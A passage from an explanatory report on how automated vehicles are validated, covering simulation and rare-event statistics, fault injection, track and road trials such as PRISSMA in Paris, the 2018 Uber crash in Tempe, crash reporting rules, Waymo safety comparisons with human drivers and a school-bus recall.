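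The grid contains 220 collisions, but 22% is not the shuttle's failure rate because the grid, unlike real crossings, has as many people sprinting at 5 m/s as walking at 1.5 m/s.

A grid also grows quickly. Three more parameters, such as the light, the person's height and the colour of their coat, would raise the number of runs to a million, which would take one computer 116 days at 10 s per run. Search methods reduce the work by using the results so far to choose the next run. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies one such method, Bayesian optimisation, to this problem. A statistical model estimates where the shuttle is likely to come closest to a collision and where there have been too few runs to tell. This finds failures sooner, but because the search targets bad cases, the share of runs that fail does not measure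 how often the shuttle would fail on its route.

### Estimating rare failures

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario, which scenario tests measure, from the average risk to society, which an acceptance criterion limits. To work out the average risk from the risk in each scenario, engineers have to account for how often each scenario occurs.

The obvious method is to draw scenarios at random, with the same frequencies as on the street, and count the failures. If the shuttle failed at exactly its limit of 2.5 in 10 million, engineers would see one failure in 4 million runs on average. They would need about 100 million runs to see 25 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. At 10 s per run, testing a single version of the software would take 32 years of computing.

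Importance sampling draws the dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then corrects for this. Each failure counts with a weight equal to its real probability, p, divided by the probability with which engineers drew it, q. The estimated failure rate over n runs is:

P = (1 ÷ n) × (sum of p ÷ q over all runs that failed)

Suppose a child runs out in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and in 1 of every 100 the person's clothes match the van behind them. The two are independent, and the shuttle fails only when both occur, and then in 2% of cases. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10 million. Engineers who do not know this rate can estimate it as follows:

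1. They make each condition occur in half of the runs, so a quarter of 10,000 runs, or 2,500, contain both.
2. About 50 of those runs end in failure.
3. Each failure has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.00004.
4. The estimate is 50 × 0.00004 ÷ 10,000 = 2 in 10 million.

Ordinary sampling would need 250 million runs to produce 50 failures. Even so, 10,000 runs are not quite enough here, because with 50 failures the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.6 in 10 million, just over the limit. With 40,000 runs, it would extend to about 2.3 in 10 million.

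The result depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If children run out in 1 of every 500 situations, the failure rate doubles to 4 in 10 million and the shuttle exceeds its limit, even though every simulated run was correct. Engineers can find the true frequency only by observing the real crossing.

Importance sampling can also overlook failures that nobody expected. In this example, about 2,500 runs contain neither condition. If the shuttle fails in none of them, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 800 ordinary situations, a bound thousands of times higher than its limit. The precise estimate covers only the dangers the engineers chose to sample more often. This is one reason to agree with Betschinske and colleagues, who reviewed ways to reduce field testing and found none that could fully replace it.

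### Injecting faults

A good driving stack rarely fails, so ordinary simulation hardly ever tests the onboard supervisor. In fault injection, engineers cause the failures themselves. They can delete a pedestrian from the stack's object list, freeze a camera image, delay messages, shift the estimated position or cut the power to a computer. They then measure whether the supervisor detects the failure, how long it takes, and whether the fallback brings the shuttle to a safe stop. Synergistic Simplex used this method by replaying commands from an empty road when an obstacle was present.

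Where engineers inject the fault determines what they test. If they delete the pedestrian from the stack's object list, the supervisor can still detect the person with its own lidar processing. If they delete the lidar points before either system receives them, they test a common-cause failure, and both systems will probably miss the person. Timing also matters, because a camera image that freezes on an empty road looks normal until someone steps out. Engineers should therefore repeat the fault at many points along the approach.

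Fault injection can provide strong evidence about the supervisor with little effort. If the supervisor catches all of about 3,000 independent injected failures, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the stack's failures. But this holds only for the kinds of failure they inject, and the tests do not measure how often common-cause failures occur on the route. Some runs should contain no fault, because a supervisor that always brakes would pass every run that contains one.

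### How far simulation differs from reality

If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the simulator can hide failures and give engineers false confidence. If they are harder, engineers can waste time on false alarms about problems that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous for the shuttle because engineers are unlikely to investigate a test that it passed.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) measured the gap between simulation and real driving by running comparable tests with software in the loop, vehicle in the loop, mixed reality and fully real driving. The study used a small-scale vehicle with a camera and lidar, its digital copy, and two driving systems, one modular and one end-to-end. It compared the vehicle's movement, perception and driving behaviour. Software in the loop and vehicle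 in the loop both simplified critical aspects of real motion and sensing. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, made perception more realistic without making the vehicle less safe or harder to control. The tests took place indoors, so they provide little evidence about rain, low sun or a loaded shuttle braking from 50 km/h.

Evidence across the field is patchy. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Although 94% reported some form of measurement or validation, only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that simulated images look realistic does not establish that a test would end the same way in the simulator as on the road.

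Small errors can also add up. Suppose the simulated shuttle reacts in 0.45 s instead of 0.5 s and brakes 5% harder than the real one. Each error might pass a separate check, but together they shorten the stopping distance at 50 km/h from 23.0 m to 21.6 m. If a person stands 22 m ahead, the simulated shuttle stops in time, but the real one hits them at about 13 km/h. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging simulations, including the EU's. All five assess single models, and it is still unresolved how to extend them to a chain of connected models.

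### Learned world models as simulators

A conventional simulator calculates images from shapes, materials and light that engineers specify. A learned world model is trained on driving recordings and generates what the sensors would measure next, given the vehicle's actions. It can produce realistic streets without anyone building each one by hand, and it can turn an ordinary recording into many dangerous variations of the same scene. Baidu launched such a model for its robotaxis in 2026.

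Generated driving scenes can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. A pedestrian may walk behind a van and never reappear, or a shuttle may stop in a shorter distance than any tyre could achieve. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that generated sensor data remain synthetic even when a model has learned their appearance from real measurements.

World models are hard to validate because a recording contains only what happened. Engineers can hide the end of a recording and compare it with the model's prediction, but this does not test what would have happened if the shuttle had braked a second earlier. For that, they need pairs of physical tests that start the same way and differ in one action. If the training data contain few wheelchair users, a driving model may fail to detect them. A world model trained on the same data may rarely generate wheelchair users, so simulated tests would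 be likely to miss the failure. World models are already useful for finding failures, which engineers can confirm by other means, but a low failure rate in a world model is weak evidence of safety.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, sets out what the draft GTR asked of manufacturers:

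- describe each simulation toolchain, with its assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty
- document estimates of numerical error
- explain any difference between simulated and real results
- match the quality of the simulation to the risk involved

London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, and so has an interest in presenting simulation as a legal duty. The draft did not set a minimum level of fidelity. A proposal of June 2026, catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, added a paragraph on the scope and limitations of each toolchain. For the shuttle, the documents might state that the brake model is valid between 10 and 50 km/h on dry and wet asphalt, in which case a simulated stop on ice would not count.

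According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, No. 185 also requires scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. The manufacturer must state its target for coverage of the ODD and how it measures that coverage, and assessors check the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. A large mileage cannot make up for untested scenarios. But Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven do not count as evidence, because the rules also require real-world trials.

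The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, supports combining the three kinds of test but criticised the draft GTR for requiring records of individual simulation staff's qualifications. It also complained that the draft does not define "sufficient" validation, and that authorities in different countries might judge the same simulation differently. The objection to staff records is reasonable, since a well-qualified team can still build a poor brake model. The lack of a threshold is harder to fix. London notes that a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, and an industry group within the standards body ASAM is still developing common measures of quality. In October 2026 the European Commission gave the UN group a list of testing and credibility provisions that need further attention.

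Authorities could adopt a method used in car safety ratings. Under a 2025 protocol from Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, a manufacturer submits simulated results for a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP picks some of the cases at random, repeats them in physical tests and scores how well the physical and simulated results agree. If they do not agree well enough, the manufacturer may have to run the simulations again.

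If the simulator were wrong in 5% of the shuttle's 1,000 runs, physically repeating 30 randomly chosen runs would reveal no error 21% of the time, while repeating 60 would reveal none only 5% of the time. Sixty stops in front of a foam pedestrian are practical, and because the manufacturer cannot know which cases the authority will choose, it has a reason to make the simulation accurate across the whole grid.

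## Validating on test tracks and public roads

The manufacturer can check whether a simulator models the illustrative shuttle's brakes correctly by having the shuttle stop sixty times in front of a foam pedestrian. But it has to test the shuttle in the streets where it will operate to find out how it copes with real pedestrians, who may hesitate, turn back or chase a ball. Engineers call this in-situ validation. These tests expose the public to a vehicle that nobody has yet shown to be safe, so developers increase the exposure in stages.

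### Gates between the stages

For the shuttle, the stages and the evidence that should open each gate might be:

| Stage | What can prevent a collision if the driving stack errs | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Safety driver, onboard supervisor | No miss in 300 staged crossings; every fallback works; results match the simulation |
| Public road with a safety driver | Safety driver, onboard supervisor | A measured rate of hidden-pedestrian situations; no takeover that replay shows would otherwise have ended in a collision |
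| Public road with nobody at the wheel and no passengers | Onboard supervisor | No stop in a dangerous place; remote staff answer in time; fire crews have practised moving the shuttle |
| Limited service at low speed | Onboard supervisor | Enough driving to support the safety case; an explanation for every serious event |

A safety driver is a trained person at the wheel who takes over when the ADS makes a mistake.

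Track tests make rare events repeatable, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that a track is much simpler than a street and that testers cannot reproduce the weather. PRISSMA, a three-year French project that began in April 2021, looked for ways to make track tests more demanding for AI-based vehicles. According to its campaign report, the project ran five trials in early 2023. One used augmented reality on a track, and two adapted existing tests to cover AI better.

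Under California rules from April 2026, manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment, and light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in each phase (Mishra, 2026). The shuttle would meet about 8,000 hidden pedestrians over that distance. If it handled all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be 1,500 times its limit. Testing over that distance can reveal common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones. The state can also restrict a fleet after approving it, by limiting its size, location and speed, and the weather in which it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

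France tests the transport service as well as the vehicle. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), guidance from the transport ministry, combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions to cover both. French law also requires dry runs, which DGITM's *Utilisation des scénarios pour la démonstration de la sécurité des STRA* distinguishes from open-road tests. A dry run can show, for instance, that the depot has too few staff to recover a stranded shuttle.

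### Designing an in-situ test

The best place to test a shuttle is its own route. In *Methodology and Procedure for Testing in Real Condition*, Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues first describe the route's layout, signs, lighting and traffic, and compare these with the vehicle's ODD. They evaluate only predefined scenarios inside the ODD. This makes the assessment fair to the vehicle, but an operator also needs to know how often the shuttle meets conditions outside its ODD, so the team should count those occasions separately.

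The test has to last long enough to include rare conditions. If the shuttle drives 200 km a day, it meets about 20 hidden pedestrians daily. If 1 in 1,000 of them is a running child, the shuttle meets one every 50 days on average, and a four-week trial has a 57% chance of including none. A summer trial would also miss low winter sun and most children on their way to school.

The team needs an independent record of what happened, known as ground truth, because the shuttle's own log omits the people it failed to detect. If a roadside lidar records 1,000 people at the crossing and the shuttle detects 990 of them, the estimated miss rate is 1%. This estimate holds even if the lidar also misses some people, provided the two systems miss people for unrelated reasons. If heavy rain affects both, the true miss rate is higher than the estimate.

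A reference vehicle with better sensors can also supply ground truth, but if it follows the shuttle, the parked vans hide mostly the same people from both vehicles. Roadside sensors on the far side of the vans avoid this problem, provided their clocks are synchronised with the shuttle's.

Before the first trip, the team should decide which events to count. Jonville and colleagues count unplanned stops in the road and slowdowns to 5 km/h or less as incidents. Analysts attribute each one to a vulnerable road user, a motor vehicle, another cause such as a branch, or no apparent reason. Incidents with no apparent reason deserve particular attention because the vehicle may be responding to phantom objects. For the shuttle, the team should also record every undetected person, every hard stop and the smallest gap in each encounter.

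The plan needs two stopping rules. One halts the trial immediately after contact with a person or an unexplained failure to brake. The other fixes how much driving the team will do before it judges the results, so that it cannot stop early because the results look good.

### Seven hours of automated driving in Paris

In *POC Implementation in Real Conditions*, Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues applied PRISSMA's method to a Level 4 prototype from the car-parts supplier Valeo. They tested the prototype in late 2023, with a safety driver on board, on the Paris2Connect route between the Austerlitz, Lyon and Bercy railway stations, where "smart poles" carry cameras and other sensors. Because they wanted to test the method, they treated the car as a black box and added only two cameras and a satellite tracker.

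The car drove for 8 hours 48 minutes, 79% of it in automated mode. Analysts watched the video, discarded footage of manual driving, and matched events to 15 predefined scenarios. They wrote up 35 events and could have included more with more time for analysis. They could not use some of the video because they had no matching record of whether the car was driving itself.

The pass criteria came from the EU's 2022 regulation. When the car crosses the path of a vehicle that has priority, the time to collision must be at least:

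T = v ÷ (2 × b) + r

Here v is the other vehicle's speed, b is its braking deceleration, set at 3 m/s², and r is its driver's reaction time, set at 1.5 s. At 50 km/h, T is 3.8 s.

When a pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The shuttle would fail this criterion at 50 km/h with a person 15 m ahead, because it would slow by only 15 km/h before hitting them. At 44 km/h it would pass but still hit the person at 24 km/h. Both collisions are failures under the shuttle's own safety target.

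The trial also covered the roadside system, which the Paris transport operator RATP uses to alert its control room. Staff checked the alarms from three weeks in November and December:

| Alarm | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Special vehicle | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| Crowd | 29 | 28 (97%) |
| Traffic jam | 151 | 148 (98%) |
| Obstacle | 29 | 19 (66%) |

At one pole, the software reported an obstacle every time it rained because the wet ground reflected light. The percentages measure how many alarms were correct, not how many events the system missed, and they exclude alarms that staff could not confirm or rule out. If a team used this obstacle detector as ground truth, about a third of the obstacles that the car appeared to miss might not exist, so people would have to check every disagreement between the detector and the car.

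The researchers had hoped to send the roadside alerts to the car, but the equipment was not mature enough, so they tested the vehicle and the infrastructure on the same route without connecting them. The roundabout trial in Waterloo did connect the two, but it measured what the sensors could observe, not how the shuttle drove. Neither trial shows that roadside data made an automated vehicle drive more safely.

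Jonville and colleagues recommend choosing the measuring equipment much earlier, automating part of the analysis, and perhaps adding a driving examiner as a passenger. They also ask how much data is enough, and who should decide what level of success is acceptable.

### The rule of three

Statistics can answer the question about data once someone has set a limit. If a vehicle fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance that it completes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

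n ≈ 3 ÷ p

After n encounters without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. In seven hours at 30 km/h, the shuttle would cover 210 km and meet about 21 hidden pedestrians. Even with no failures in those encounters, engineers could only be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 14% of such situations.

To show that it meets its limit of 2.5 failures in 10 million encounters, the shuttle must complete 3 ÷ 0.00000025 = 12 million encounters without a failure, which means driving 120 million km. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 200 km a day, would take about 16 years.

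The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate a death rate this low to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles can be enough to test an injury rate.

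Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles, so a large operator can now cover distances on this scale. But Waymo changed its sensors and software over that distance, while the formula assumes one system with a constant failure rate. The formula also assumes that the test includes the same mix of people, light and weather as the later service.

A shuttle that only just meets its limit would almost certainly fail the test. Allowing some failures helps good systems pass but requires more driving:

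| Failures allowed | Distance needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 190 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 252 million km | 39% | 97% |

The team must choose the row in advance. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 190 million km. A shuttle exactly at its limit would now have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance again. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under the standard test, the manufacturer must start again after a failure. Sequential tests, which reassess the evidence as it arrives, allow the team to continue. But they seldom shorten a test in which no failures occur, unless the manufacturer accepts a high risk that a good system will fail the test.

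A lower confidence level also shortens the test. The worked example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which would reduce the shuttle's distance to 44 million km. But a shuttle exactly at its limit would then have a one-in-three chance of passing.

### Near misses and earlier evidence

Surrogate measures are events that happen more often than collisions and may predict them, such as small gaps or hard braking. In extreme value analysis, engineers fit a curve to the smallest gaps they observed and extend it to a gap of zero. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies whose predicted collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, even though the studies used far less driving than the standard test needs. The predictions depended strongly on the choice of measure.

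Suppose the shuttle stops less than 2 m from a person in 100 of 100,000 encounters, and less than 1.5 m away in 10 of them. If each half-metre closer continues to be ten times rarer, a collision occurs in 1 of 10 million encounters, which is within the limit. But chance alone could easily have produced 14 stops under 1.5 m instead of 10, and the same calculation would then give about 4 collisions in 10 million encounters, which is over the limit.

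The method also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of ordinary near misses. This is plausible for late braking. But if the perception system misses someone completely, the shuttle could hit that person after stopping 3 m short of everyone else, with no earlier trend towards smaller gaps. Surrogates are therefore better evidence about planning and braking than about perception.

Testing two safeguards separately also reduces the driving required. The shuttle needs about 37,000 encounters to show with 97.5% confidence that its driving stack misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. It needs about 3,700 injected failures to show with the same confidence that the onboard supervisor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the stack's errors. If the two safeguards fail independently, both miss the same person in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters, with at least 95% confidence. This shortens the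 road test from 120 million km to 370,000 km, but almost all of the saving depends on independence, and even a small share of common-cause failures would invalidate the result.

Engineers can also test the shuttle where dangerous situations are common. On a street with two hidden pedestrians per km, it would reach 12 million encounters after 6 million km. This works only if those encounters are as difficult as the ones on the shuttle's normal route, or if engineers know how to correct for the difference. Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for this correction in road tests.

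Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to include earlier evidence. Engineers express what they already believe about the failure rate as a probability distribution, then update it with new results. If an earlier version drove 60 million km without a failure and the new one behaves identically, only 60 million of the shuttle's 120 million km remain. But the starting belief can matter as much as the data. Jeffreys' prior, a widely used choice, reduces the 120 million km to 77 million without any earlier driving. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral starting belief until there is an accepted way to include experience with other systems.

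### The fatal test in Tempe

Until a developer has this evidence, it relies on the safety driver. On 18 March 2018, that safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | ADS | Operator |
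|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looks down |
| 2.6 s | Classification changes to "bicycle", not yet on a collision course | Looks down |
| 1.2 s | Software identifies an imminent collision and suppresses braking for 1 s | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
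| 0.2 s | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looks ahead |
| 0.02 s | Switches off because the operator is steering | Begins to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 s later.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had suppressed emergency braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and the software would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

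The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone, and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator. It seldom checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, although it had caught 18 people breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking system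 on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. The average American death rate would predict 0.006 deaths over that distance, so the absence of an earlier death was no evidence of safety. Operators often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. The company therefore knew about the hazard but relied on operators to compensate for software that could not handle it properly.

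Reliable automation makes the operator's job harder because people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and the NTSB concludes of such monitoring that "humans are very poor at this task". A developer can monitor operators' attention in real time, put a second person in the car and keep the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on. Uber did all three when it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

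The lower speed matters most at the shuttle's hidden crossing. A safety driver who reacts in 1 s needs 30 m to stop from 50 km/h, so even an attentive driver could not avoid a person who steps out 15 m ahead. From 22 km/h, the same driver stops in about 9 m. The first road trials should therefore pass the vans at 22 km/h or less, whether the system or the safety driver is driving.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

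A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving, and a simple count gives each one the same weight. The Tempe trip included at least two. One came about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system handed over control and the operator switched it back on within seconds. The other came when the operator began to steer 0.02 s before the impact.

Counting how often safety drivers take over also penalises careful testing, because a nervous driver on a difficult street is likely to take over more often than an inattentive one on an empty road. A company can improve its figures by choosing easier routes or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, but waiting longer makes the tests more dangerous.

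California used to require reports of every disengagement, including precautionary ones. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver's takeover now counts only when the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. Manufacturers must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The narrower definition of a disengagement excludes many trivial events, but a shuttle can fail to detect a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned, and it is unclear whether a takeover in that case would count.

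A better measure is what would have happened without each intervention. Engineers can estimate this by replaying the scene in simulation, letting the software continue, and recording whether the vehicle would have hit anyone and at what speed. Because the simulation must predict how other people would have reacted, engineers should try several reactions and report the worst plausible result as well as the most likely one.

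### New cities and new software

Jonville and colleagues regard a test result as valid for one technical configuration in one context. Taken literally, this would mean that validation has to start again for every new street and every update. Separating the evidence by what it depends on is more practical.

Braking tests on dry and wet asphalt carry over to another city if the vehicle, load and slopes are comparable, but the manufacturer has to measure the number of hidden pedestrians per km again. Perception results carry over only partly, because clothing, delivery bikes or winter light may differ in the new city. Before starting a service there, the manufacturer could run the shuttle with a safety driver for several weeks and compare its miss rate with that in the original city. With 3,000 encounters and no misses, it could exclude a miss rate above 1 in 1,000, but a small deterioration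 could go undetected.

CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that heavy lorries need a million test miles before deployment in the state. Up to 400,000 of those miles may come from other jurisdictions, provided the ODD there is comparable and the company supplies equivalent safety data, such as crash reports.

After a software change, engineers can replay old sensor recordings through the new version. Betschinske and colleagues warn that replay no longer replaces new driving if the sensors have changed, since even a different mounting position can affect detection. Correcting a spelling mistake on the shuttle's passenger display needs no road test. After retraining the pedestrian detector, however, engineers should repeat the replay, the 300 track crossings and the supervised road trial, because a model that improves on average can get worse at detecting wheelchair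 users.

No manufacturer could repeat the full 120 million km for each update. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles would need 600 days, and with a new perception model every three months, no version would complete more than about 18 million km. Driving that distance without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 6.6 times the limit.

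## Monitoring safety in service

When a fleet's software changes every few months, road testing can't be completed in time to show that each version meets the safety limit, so some of the evidence has to come from vehicles in service. In-service monitoring means collecting, investigating and reporting safety events after deployment. It should also establish whether each correction worked.

### From an event to a confirmed correction

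Suppose the illustrative shuttle brakes late in the rain and stops 20 cm from a pedestrian at the hidden crossing. The operator then has six tasks:

1. **Detect the event.** Hard braking triggers an upload of the sensor data.
2. **Report it**, if the law requires a report.
3. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the data and find that water on a lens delayed detection by 0.3 s.
4. **Correct it.** The shuttles pass the vans more slowly in rain until engineers have fitted a better lens washer.
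5. **Retest.** The engineers repeat the wet crossing on a track, along with situations that the shuttle already handled well.
6. **Check the result in service.** Late braking in rain should become rarer per encounter.

Automatic triggers miss mistakes that the software treats as normal driving. For example, triggers based on hard braking or contact do not detect a car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus. Operators therefore also need complaints, police citations and footage from other people's cameras. The NTSB notes that school buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing their extended stop arms.

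Confirming that a correction worked takes a long time if the fault is rare. Suppose a fault recurs once every 500,000 km and a fleet of 100 shuttles drives 20,000 km a day. By the rule of three, the fleet must drive 1.5 million km without a recurrence, which takes 75 days, to show with 95% confidence that the fault has become rarer at all. Showing a 90% reduction takes 15 million km without a recurrence, or about two years. Engineers can learn more quickly by counting the relevant encounters, such as approaches to stopped school buses, and by staging more of them on a track.

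### What manufacturers must report

Once in force, UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Under the UN test method behind the rules, the purposes of this work are to confirm the safety case with field data, find new test scenarios and share lessons with other manufacturers. The details are still changing. In October 2026 the European Commission submitted candidate amendments on monitoring and reporting, and a British paper raised questions about what a vehicle must record and report after it reaches a mitigated risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

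The United States already collects crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. The order applies if the ADS was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any with a death, an injured person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian struck. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

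On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

The order covers crashes regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash with* reproduces a report about a Waymo car that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. Waymo had to report the crash because the SUV's driver went to hospital. A raw count of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well the cars drive. The order also does not require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without crashing.

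### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

A fair comparison of driverless and human-driven vehicles needs the same outcome, similar roads and a known distance for both. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, published such a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) through January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built the human benchmark from police records for the same areas, road types and vehicle types.

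Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates for all three outcomes in the study: crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury. The rate for the most severe outcome was 85% lower. The largest gain came from collisions between vehicles at junctions:

| Outcome of junction collisions | Reduction against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
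|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76–98% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common than among human drivers, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since driven more than three times that distance. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. The newer figure covers more driving, but it comes from Waymo itself, and the peer-reviewed results do not extend to it.

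### Criticisms and replies

The choice of roads can distort the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo picks its service areas. Matching the benchmark to the same cities and road types removes much of this problem. Waymo's researchers also argue that the cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. But the result cannot be extended to freeways, snow or rural roads, because the cars had hardly driven in those conditions.

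Under-reporting affects crash data for human drivers more than data for driverless fleets. NHTSA estimates that police do not record about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of those with only property damage, so researchers adjust the human benchmark upwards. If police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet has 1, the fleet's rate is 50% lower than the recorded rate but 66% lower than the adjusted rate of 2.9. Airbag deployments and serious injuries are harder to overlook, so comparisons based on them depend less on the under-reporting estimate.

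Adjusting for under-reporting does not account for empty cars. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and an empty car that hits a wall cannot injure anyone inside. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but part of the reduction may come from having fewer people to injure. Comparing airbag deployments instead of injuries partly avoids this problem.

Company authorship is a reason for caution, but not for dismissing the study. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage. Insurance claims are a partly separate source. In a 2024 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Waymo staff also co-wrote, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. An independent group with access to the raw mileage data could resolve this concern.

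Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be expected to cause 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of having none. Estimates based on serious injuries are also imprecise. If a benchmark predicts 13 serious crashes and a fleet has 2, the reduction is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 98%, even if the benchmark is exact.

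There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of ordinary injury crashes on city streets than the average human driver. None of the criticisms seems enough to explain reductions this large.

### Other operators

The result does not transfer to companies that use other sensors and software in other cities. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by mid-2026. An earlier Waymo study used a human benchmark of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average roughly one such crash over Tesla's distance and have a 35% chance of having none, so a record with no injury crashes would have proved little.

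Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million km in automated mode by the end of October, including driving with a person on board. That is far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers, but researchers would need the driverless distance in each city, a record of every crash above a fixed threshold, and local human crash rates that count the same outcomes. Unlike the United States, China does not publish individual crash reports.

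### A school-bus fault that caused no crash

Waymo's problem with school buses did not affect its injury statistics, because it involved no known collisions. The company explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. Each feature had a sensible purpose, but together they could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

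The filing dates each stage of the response:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and drives on, the first known case |
| 25 September–14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| October | Engineers notice a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release an urgent fix |
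| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars in stages |
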